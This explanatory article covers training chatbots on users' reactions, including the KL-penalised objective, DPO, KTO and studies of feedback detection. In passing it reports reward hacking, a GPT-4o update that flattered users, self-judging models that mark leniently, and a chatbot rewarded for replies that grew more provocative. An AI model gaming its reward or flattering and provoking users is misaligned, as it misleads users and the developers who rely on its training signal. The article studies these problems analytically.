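# Can a language model improve by learning from its own conversations with users?

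## What would it mean for a model to learn from its own conversations?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further on example answers and ratings, many of them from paid annotators. They usually don't change the weights after releasing the model, so nothing users write changes it until the developers train it again.

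Users' replies still contain information. People point out mistakes, rephrase their questions, or say thanks and leave. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter of users' messages in a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations were second attempts that carried some feedback. They want developers to train on this material directly, and define learning from human interaction as improving models "through natural, continual exchanges with real users". They argue that annotators judge isolated requests out of context, and that the supply of conversations grows with use rather than with the labelling budget, as annotators' judgements do.

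The proposal amounts to a loop:

1. The developer deploys a model.
2. The service logs its conversations.
3. A program goes through the logs and extracts a signal from users' reactions. The signal may come from explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, or from implicit feedback, meaning whatever the user says or does next.
4. A training run uses the signal to update the weights, so that answers of the kind that went well become more likely.
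5. The developer deploys the updated model, and the next logs record reactions to that one.

Because of the fifth step, each version of the model helps to produce the conversations that train its successor, whereas ordinary training data stay the same however the model turns out. Researchers call data on-policy when the current version of the model produced them, although according to the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background*, many people also use the term for data from a slightly earlier checkpoint. On-policy data are useful because they show the mistakes the model makes now, but they also let an error in step 3 carry over into the next round.

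Companies already sell tools for retraining a model on data from its own use. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open-source model to their working applications, collect data on how well it performs, and retrain it automatically. Investors valued the 18-person company at $300 million.

### Adaptation that leaves the weights alone

A chatbot can seem to learn without any of this. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The next answer will probably be a single word. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses this example and starts from the observation that models can often correct themselves after seeing the complaint. But the complaint affects the model's answers only while it is part of the text the model is reading. In a new conversation that text is gone, and the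 same request may well get the same full sentence.

Memory features usually work through the text too. The service stores notes about a user and inserts them into the prompts of later conversations. Jin and colleagues built something similar, in which a language model summarises a user's past conversations into a "persona". They also used personas during training, but when the finished model answers a question, the persona is just extra text in the prompt, and the service can revise it without changing the weights. Deleting the notes removes their effect. A weight update can't be removed this way, and it affects every user of the model, including people who never gave any feedback.

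### Two ways to change the weights

We can describe a weight update precisely by treating the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a given prompt. Training shifts probability from some answers to others.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. The developer supplies a prompt and a good answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. This requires someone to have a good answer already, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.

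Users do not give a numerical score with every message, so developers usually estimate one with a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good people would find an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. First, supervised fine-tuning produces a starting model. Second, that model writes pairs of answers, human labellers pick the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Third, reinforcement learning trains the starting model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A developer who wants to learn from conversations can keep most of this process and replace the labellers' picks with users' reactions.

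The reward used in training is always a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formally distinguishes the true reward, which the developer would like to maximise but nobody has access to, from the function that training maximises instead. Where the two differ, a policy can raise its training reward without doing better at what that reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

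### The objective and its solution

Developers commonly guard against this by charging the policy for moving away from where it started. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the policy in training and r(y) for the reward of answer y. The objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average over answers that π would give. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

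KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

It equals zero when the two distributions match and is positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety so that the policy does not settle on one high-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that without the penalty, training can end in a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. However, *Gradient Regularization* cites recent training projects that left it out.

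This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines of algebra. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and for any policy π whatever it becomes

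β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second part subtracts a positive amount unless π equals π*, so π* is the only best choice. Dymetman notes that control theorists had the same formula in the 2000s, and people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

To see what the formula does, suppose a user asks a tax question to which the starting model has three possible answers. One is right but curt, one is right and clear, and one is wrong but friendly. The user cannot check the tax code, so the curt answer gets a reward of 0 and the other two get 1 each. Let β be 0.5, so exp(1/β) is about 7.39.

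| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but curt | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Right and clear | 0.25 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| Wrong but friendly | 0.05 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76, a large success by the measure that training uses. Much of the improvement is real, since the model now usually gives the clear answer. But the chance of a right answer has fallen from 95% to 87%.

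The policy stops there because of the penalty. The new distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.45 from the old one, so the objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or roughly 0.54. Giving the clear answer every time would earn the full reward of 1, but the penalty would reduce the objective to about 0.31, barely above the 0.30 for not training. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the old one, and at β = 2 the wrong answer reaches only 7%.

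The two answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio of five to one, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. The right answer gains on the other only if its reward is higher. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, so this kind of training reweights what the model can already produce.

When training repeats, the developer can start each round from the updated model and measure the penalty from there. If the example runs a second time this way with the same rewards, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 16%. Two rounds at β = 0.5 give exactly the same result as one round at β = 0.25. If the friendly answer had scored even slightly above the clear one, enough rounds would make it nearly certain. A penalty that looks strict in each round therefore gives little protection over many rounds, unless the developer keeps measuring it from the original model.

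Real training only approximates this. Computing Z would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible in practice, so the training procedure samples answers, scores them, subtracts the penalty from each score and updates the weights in many small steps. All prompts share the same weights, so training on tax questions can also change answers on other topics.

### The self-feeding chatbot

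The idea is older than RLHF for chatbots, and an early version used no reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built what they called a self-feeding chatbot for small talk. It was tiny by present standards, with one or two network layers. It ranked about 128,000 replies that people had written and sent the top one, rather than composing its own sentences.

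A second component estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how satisfied the user was. It learned from 1,000 examples rated by crowdworkers, and its input included the user's latest message and the conversation before it. When the estimate was above 0.5, the system stored the user's message as an example of what to say at that point. The bot therefore imitated the human's messages, never its own, which makes sense in small talk because both parties are doing the same job, but would make much less sense for a bot that answers tax questions. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said. The system also stored the user's reply to this question, and the network learned to predict such feedback as a side task.

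Hancock and colleagues retrained the bot and tested whether it could pick the reply a person had given out of 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when the bot started with 20,000 ordinary human conversation examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with the full 131,000. Asking for help was more efficient than imitation. 20,000 pieces of feedback improved accuracy about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, even though nearly half of the feedback would have made no sense as a reply. Fresher feedback helped slightly more, as a model retrained halfway through the collection reached 37.1%, compared with 36.7% for one that was not.

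In one side experiment, the researchers tried to spot the bot's mistakes from its own uncertainty instead of from the user's reaction. Uncertainty scored at most 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, while the satisfaction estimate scored 0.84. In another, they trained the bot on its own past replies. Its accuracy dropped from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when they kept only replies after which the user seemed satisfied. They found that dissatisfied people complain in a few recognisable ways, while a very good reply leads to more normal conversation and is hard to pick out.

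This is weak evidence about current systems. The users were crowdworkers told to chat, the system went through the loop once or twice, and the test measured similarity to human small talk, where a reply is seldom wrong in the way an answer about tax can be.

### What makes a judge external

In the tax example, the result depended on the reward, but the mathematics did not specify where the reward came from. We can trust a source of reward scores if it meets two conditions. First, its scores must reflect whether the answer is right or did what the user asked, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Second, the model in training must not be able to alter the source or influence its scores except by giving better answers. A source that meets both conditions is an external judge. A good set of tests for a computer program comes close, provided the model cannot edit the tests.

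User approval can fail on both counts. People often ask because they do not know the answer, so they may thank the model for a mistake. The model can also influence their reaction, since a confident tone or a compliment can win approval that the content does not deserve. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users.

A model's own judgement always fails the second condition, however accurate it is on the first day. The weights that produce the answer also produce the mark, so an update that changes one can change the other, and more lenient marking raises the reward just as well as better work does. That does not make the signal worthless. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the loop nightly on a very small model that shopped in a simulated online store for simulated users. Each night the model trained on those of the day's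 attempts that a judge had accepted. With the true outcome as judge, its score on a fixed exam rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. With the model as its own judge the score reached 55 in the same week, and by day 14 it had dropped to 27. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the self-judging model also got to retry attempts it had marked as bad, and most of what any version learned was simply to complete a purchase.)

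Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a second small model with frozen weights that read the user's reaction. In the store, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, four of the five runs under the most careful version of this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but their scores had fallen sharply by day 60. Kongsilp then tried the loop on a customer-service test, in which another language model played a customer who could not see the company's database and so could not tell whether the agent had really changed the booking. The judge correctly read these customers as sincerely grateful, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcome also lowered that share, to 13%, so the judge does not account for the whole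 decline. The gap was much wider on airline bookings, which both versions practised. The model completed 35% of those tasks when trained on the true outcome and 2% when trained on the customers' thanks.

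## What do users' replies reveal about an answer, and how reliably?

Some replies are more informative than those customers' thanks. A user who writes "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" has pointed out the mistake and supplied the correction.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts replies that give feedback into five types. A message counts as feedback if part of it refers to the model's last answer. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. The 223 conversations left after filtering contained 101 cases of feedback.

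| Type of reply | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A correction shows the developer what a better answer would contain, while "that's incorrect" only marks the answer as bad. A request for clarification is milder, because it often means the answer was on the right track but incomplete. Rephrasing is the hardest type of feedback to spot, because a rephrased request looks like any other request unless it is read with the message before it. Praise is easy to spot but rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting a model helps users get what they came for, while thanking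 it doesn't.

### Why counts of the same conversations disagree

Most research on this subject uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o label WildChat's million-conversation edition, and counted 26.51% of messages as second attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-ups (users' next messages after an answer) from a later, larger edition and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, label them. About 82% were labeled neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

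These percentages have different bases. Jin and colleagues divide by all user messages, including the 27.07% that open a conversation and so can't be reactions to an answer. Excluding those raises re-attempts with feedback to 36% of follow-ups and praise to 1.7%. On this common base, the two counts disagree more, with 38% of follow-ups carrying feedback in Jin and colleagues' count and 18% in the other.

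Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the instructions given to the labelling models. Jin and colleagues count implicit feedback, and they list "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction. Peng and colleagues' instructions require strong and explicit evidence, and class a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly shows approval or displeasure. Peng and colleagues also removed some material before labelling, including messages that came after more than 20 turns. Feedback is most frequent in long conversations. In Jin and colleagues' count, re-attempts with feedback make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

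A third count is higher still. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Earlier hand labels had covered only scattered messages. Their turn-by-turn figures for WildChat add up to 165 follow-ups with feedback out of 179.

| Who labelled the WildChat follow-ups | What counted as feedback | Share with feedback |
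|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Explicit approval or displeasure | 18% |
| GPT-4o | Explicit or implicit feedback, including refinements of the request | 38% |
| Researchers, by hand | Any of the five types in the taxonomy | 92% |

The hand-labelled sample is small and its conversations are long, with about six user messages each, when the average WildChat conversation has two or three turns. But length isn't the whole explanation, because even among the second messages 30 of 34 counted as feedback. (The LMSYS conversations came from a set already known to contain feedback, so they are no guide to how common it is.)

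A developer could therefore find five times as much feedback in similar logs just by choosing a looser definition and longer conversations. Praise is rare in all the counts, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their own automatic labelling over all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and found about 15 cases of negative feedback for every positive one.

### How accurately can people and programs spot feedback?

People do not fully agree on which messages count as feedback, or on what type of feedback they are. Two of the researchers on Liu and colleagues' paper each labelled the same 54 or so conversations. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 on whether a message was feedback at all (Don-Yehiya and colleagues had measured 0.65), 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact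 type. That is respectable agreement for this sort of task, but two careful readers still differ on many messages.

Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so learning from them depends on detecting feedback automatically. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and a prompt containing worked examples. 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of all the feedback in the conversations (its recall). The prompt from the earlier study had higher precision (76.0%) but lower recall (27.0%).

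If 500 of 1,000 follow-ups carry feedback, a detector with 35.9% recall would find about 180 of them and miss 320. At 61.1% precision, it would flag about 294 messages in total, including about 114 that carry no feedback. A developer who trained on the flagged messages would be treating an ordinary message, such as the user's next question, as a reaction to the last answer nearly two times in five.

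These percentages are rough. The published breakdown implies that 67% of the messages in the test carried feedback, so picking messages at random would have given better precision than the detector. The detector also scored 55.4% when separating positive, negative and neutral messages, but only 41.6% on the easier task of separating feedback from everything else. Merging the positive and negative labels can only remove errors, so the researchers must have scored the two tests differently. In the three-way test, about 30% of the messages the detector flagged as negative were actually negative.

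Other detectors balance precision and recall differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first detector, built on the open model Mixtral, flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 they had found by hand, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of its mistakes were arguable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer, and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?", which the detector classified as a request for clarification and the human annotator as a new question. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from their strict prompt by hand and found the positive and negative ones mostly right, but nearly everything else was labelled neutral. Newer models will probably beat all of these figures, though they can't remove disagreements among human readers.

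### Noise and bias

An unreliable detector is less damaging than it sounds, provided its mistakes are random. Suppose 60% of users would complain about answer A and 50% about answer B, and a detector gives the wrong label to 30% of follow-ups, whichever answer they concern. In general, if the detector reverses each label with probability e, a true complaint rate p turns into a recorded rate of

e + (1 − 2e) · p

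which comes to 54% for A and 50% for B. B is still ahead. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, so the developer needs more replies to be confident of it: about 1,250 per answer instead of 200, if the gap should be twice its standard error. That is a sixfold increase, which a service with millions of users can easily afford.

Bias is error that is consistently in the same direction. In the tax example, suppose 1,000 users get the wrong but friendly answer, and the 100 who know enough to notice the error all complain. Another 1,000 get the right but curt answer, and 150 complain about its tone, so the wrong answer ranks higher. With a million users for each answer, the totals would be 100,000 and 150,000, and the developer would only be more confident in the wrong ranking. Averaging n replies shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√n but doesn't reduce the bias.

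#### Who replies

Jin and colleagues observed that some users give very little feedback, while others reveal clear and consistent preferences. Feedback is most common in the later turns of a conversation, which users who give up after one bad answer never reach.

Training on conversations from many different users seems to help. Jin and colleagues got better models by training on conversations from 1,268 users than on a similar amount of data from just ten. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they drew a fixed amount of data from ten times as many people. One plausible reason is that each person has habits, such as always wanting longer answers. These habits differ between people, so they partly cancel out across a thousand users, but with only ten they create a bias that more messages from the same people can't fix. Tastes that nearly everyone shares, such as a liking for compliments,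 won't cancel out however many people take part.

#### What users can check

Users can easily tell when an answer is in the wrong language, but they can seldom tell when a tax rule in it is out of date. Even people paid to check answers can struggle. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked revised answers and couldn't be sure that a revision had introduced no new errors. The researchers also tried having people choose the better of two revised answers, but found this too difficult to do at scale because the answers were long and the topics so varied. Ordinary users have less time and usually see only one answer.

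Users' idea of a good answer can also conflict with the developer's. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and requests chosen at random, using 1,000 of each from both collections. An automatic toxicity score was slightly higher for the requests that led to praise. On reading the examples, the researchers found that people tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. In the LMSYS conversations, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), and users gave praise to encourage the model to continue. The researchers don't report how many of the praised answers went along with inappropriate requests, but a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these too.

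The same problem appears when users complain because a model correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints in a training set of roughly 186,000 examples (0.3%) and corrected their labels. To measure the effect, they also trained a reward model without the correction and tested both versions on pairs of answers to sensitive requests, where the right choice was the refusal. The corrected version chose the refusal 90.4% of the time, and the uncorrected version chose it 28.5% of the time. On harmless requests, where the right choice was to answer, the uncorrected version did better, at 97.0% against 72.0%, apparently because it had learned to score refusals low in general. These few hundred errors mattered more than random ones would have because they all penalized correct refusals, and the training set contained little else on such requests to outweigh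 them.

#### What silence means

Most follow-ups contain no clear judgment of the previous answer. Peng and colleagues examined a sample of follow-ups labelled neutral and found that about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. A user who changes the subject may be satisfied, may have missed a mistake, or may have decided that arguing is pointless.

Users can leave many of a chatbot's errors unmentioned. In a sample of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, annotators had marked 48 errors by the bot, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 cases of feedback from users. The ratio may be very different for current systems. An earlier taxonomy had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because nobody can recognise these cases without already knowing that the answer was wrong. If a developer counts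 a lack of feedback as approval, training rewards errors that users miss. Excluding those cases avoids this problem, but then the training data contain only errors that somebody noticed.

Filtering can help with both noise and bias, as long as the filter has information that the replies lack. Among other checks, Jin and colleagues used a reward model to throw out revised answers that scored lower than the originals. Training on users' feedback raised the model's win rate in their user-based evaluation by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it. The reward model had been trained beforehand, so most of that gain depended on its scores as well as on the users.

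### Does a complaint contain anything useful?

A real complaint might still be worthless for training if a good model could have written the better answer without it. Liu and colleagues tested this on conversations with older models, mostly Vicuna-13B in one collection and 2023 versions of GPT in the other. They had GPT-4o-mini revise each old answer using the user's complaint, and also answer the same request from scratch. A reward model then scored the answers twice, once given only the original request and once given the complaint as well.

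| Share of comparisons won by the first answer named | LMSYS, request only | LMSYS, with complaint | WildChat, request only | WildChat, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite against old answer | 61% | 89% | 46% | 84% |
| Answer from scratch against old answer | 86% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| Rewrite against answer from scratch | 19% | 48% | 9% | 44% |
| Old model's second try against its first | 25% | 58% | 29% | 74% |

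When the scorer sees only the user's request, it rates the answer written from scratch above the rewrite in at least four cases out of five. When it also sees the complaint, and so what the user went on to ask for, the rewrite does almost as well. So the rewrites do contain something the user wanted that the scorer can't detect from the request alone. But they never do better than the answers from scratch, even in the setting that should favour them most.

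The fairer way of scoring depends on the purpose. The scorer that reads the complaint measures whether the new answer would have satisfied the user who complained. But a model in training has to answer other people who send the same request, and they may not share the complaint.

#### The training result

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They used three sets of answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini: new answers to random requests, new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, and rewrites guided by the complaints. Because GPT-4o-mini was stronger than either model, imitating its answers might help whichever set was used, so the other two sets need to be compared with the answers to random requests.

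On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the guided rewrites beat the random baseline in three of four cases. Vicuna trained on WildChat data scored 6.86 with the guided rewrites and 6.19 with the baseline. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, the guided rewrites did worse than the baseline in all four cases. Mistral trained on WildChat data scored 31.8 with them and 56.2 with the baseline. Vicuna ended up slightly below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Training with KTO, a method that uses only whether the user's reaction was positive or negative, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both collections.

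Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. WildBench requests mostly spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the written instructions less closely.

#### Were the judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these understate the value of feedback, because automatic judges are bad at recognising the improvements it brings. In their main experiment, they planted errors so that they would know the right corrections. They took strong answers to 500 hard requests, mostly in mathematics and code, and had a model insert four kinds of error: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses the words that limit it to those accounts. Two models, Gemini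 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers with and without a short, simulated complaint.

Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% when given a complaint that explained the correction. Qwen fixed 49.2% and 80.8%. Vaguer complaints, such as "wrong" or "nope", helped less, adding about three percentage points for Gemini and ten for Qwen. In a repeat of the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the share of complaints that the revision addressed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

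A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the real conversations, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback had dealt with the problem, that revision should therefore have won, but the judge chose it only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Yet when the same judge compared an answer containing a planted error with the undamaged original, it picked the original at least 96% of the time. It seems to miss errors when two answers also differ in style and layout, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes to both.

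The results on planted errors are good evidence that complaints contain information a model would otherwise miss, and that judges can overlook the benefit. The evidence from real conversations is weaker because revisions were judged on whether they did what the user asked, which favors the revision whose writer had read the request. The automatic verdicts also agreed poorly with human ones, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

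The argument also doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' findings. Their scorer was given the complaint in half of the comparisons and still did not favor the rewrites. The same kind of automatic judge scored both of their benchmarks and found gains on one and losses on the other, so a general failure to detect corrections would not by itself explain the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they did no training.

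One of their side results may help to explain the losses. Before the test on real conversations, they had a model remove feedback that would not improve the answer for other people with the same question, and only 47.9% of the feedback remained. In a typical example of removed feedback, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A revision that follows this feedback is better for that user, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, and the effect would look much like the one they suspected on WildBench, where a model that guesses at unstated wishes pays less attention to the stated ones.

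## How can approval or displeasure be turned into a reward?

To train on a user's reaction, a developer needs an interpreter, which classifies the reaction as favourable or not, and an update rule, which uses the result to change the model's weights. The interpreter can be as simple as a word count or as complex as another language model, and it introduces most of the errors. Its output must suit the update rule, which needs either a better and a worse answer to the same prompt or a single answer marked good or bad.

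### DPO: learning from pairs of answers

Standard RLHF trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on people's comparisons directly. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

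Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

DPO then replaces each reward with the expression derived earlier from the KL-penalised objective, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The β log Z terms cancel, because both answers have the same prompt and so the same Z, and nobody has to compute it. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

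−log σ( β log( π(w)/π₀(w) ) − β log( π(l)/π₀(l) ) )

Training lowers this loss by making w more probable relative to l than it was in the starting model.

In the tax question, with β at 0.5, both logarithms are zero before training, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If 73% of people prefer the clear answer to the curt one, the average loss is lowest when the difference inside σ is 1, which means moving the ratio of clear to curt answers from 0.25 : 0.70 to 0.63 : 0.24. Rewards of 1 and 0 led to the same ratio earlier. But the loss determines only that ratio, so if nobody compared the friendly wrong answer with anything, its probability can still rise.

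DPO also changes the model's weights a lot for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and hardly at all for pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The weighting has a drawback with user data, because a pair with swapped labels looks just like a pair that the policy ranks wrongly, and both have a large effect on the model.

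The bigger obstacle is that users seldom see two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-down identifies a bad answer, but the developer still has to find a better one to pair with it.

### KTO: learning from single answers

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a training loss that needs only answers marked good or bad, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

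For each answer, let s(y) = log( π(y)/π₀(y) ), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The reference point is z₀ = KL(π ‖ π₀), the average of s over the answers that the policy now gives. The losses are

good answer: λ₊ · ( 1 − σ( β(s(y) − z₀) ) )

bad answer: λ₋ · ( 1 − σ( β(z₀ − s(y)) ) )

The loss falls as s(y) moves further above the reference point z₀ for a good answer, or further below it for a bad one. If the policy makes a praised answer more likely only by drifting far from the starting model in general, z₀ rises too, so the loss barely improves. Sampling enough new answers to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a training batch with the answer to a different prompt.

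The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal amounts of good and bad data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 15 complaints for every piece of praise, roughly the ratio in LMSYS-Chat-1M, each praised answer would need 15 to 22.5 times the weight of a criticised one. An answer gets the same extra weight if the interpreter mistakes the user's message for praise.

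KTO seems to cope with lopsided data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the rest still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, and the resulting model beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO (the margins of error overlap). These experiments used existing preference datasets, not reactions taken from users' follow-up messages.

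The loss also handles some kinds of noise well. An example has the most influence when s(y) is near z₀ and very little when it is far from it, so KTO tends to learn little from an answer marked good that the policy keeps giving a very low probability. Such an answer may be mislabelled, although Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it may also be a hard example the model needs. At the start of training, however, s(y) and z₀ are both zero, so every example has full influence, including the wrong answers that users thanked the model for.

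Neither rule is best in every setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that no loss is, and DPO or plain imitation does better than KTO in some of the experiments below.

### Rules about what the user does next

The simplest way to turn a user's reaction into a reward is to write a rule in advance. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several rules on conversations containing 3.1 million user messages to BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. One rule counted a chatbot message as good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words, and others required a reply of at least five words that existing sentiment and emotion classifiers judged positive or joyful.

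A chatbot has to choose its message before the user reacts, so the researchers trained a classifier for each rule to predict whether the user's next message would satisfy that rule. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This didn't change BlenderBot's weights, but picking the best of 20 still favours whatever the rule rewards.

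Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with those of the ordinary chatbot. Net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the selected message won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether messages were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels on such questions matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What counted as a good message | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
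|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding the chatbot for getting a reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, the highest of any version, with no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering one more time. Rewarding joyful replies halved that share to 8.5%, though the researchers warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 messages per version. If so, the rise is a little under two standard errors and could be chance, while the fall is less likely to be.

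With this method, the people who write the rule decide what every reaction means without reading it, so they can mistake the reason for it. For example, a 20-word reply may be an angry rant. The reply rule would probably work even worse for an assistant that answers tax questions, because a user who gets a complete answer has no reason to write again.

### A language model that reads the follow-up

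A language model can at least tell clear approval from clear displeasure in a user's reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Mixtral label users' follow-up messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, then fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. A human annotator who didn't know which model wrote which answer preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the original's in 69% of comparisons for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 81.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and 77% for Mistral-7B.

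The original models were pretrained but not yet trained to hold a conversation, so almost any decent chat data might have helped. To check this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. They also took the model trained on praised answers and trained it further with KTO, adding answers that users had called wrong. They used two open reward models and GPT-4 to compare each trained model with the original Mistral.

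| Judge | Random conversations | Praised answers | Praised answers, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68% | 72% | 75% |
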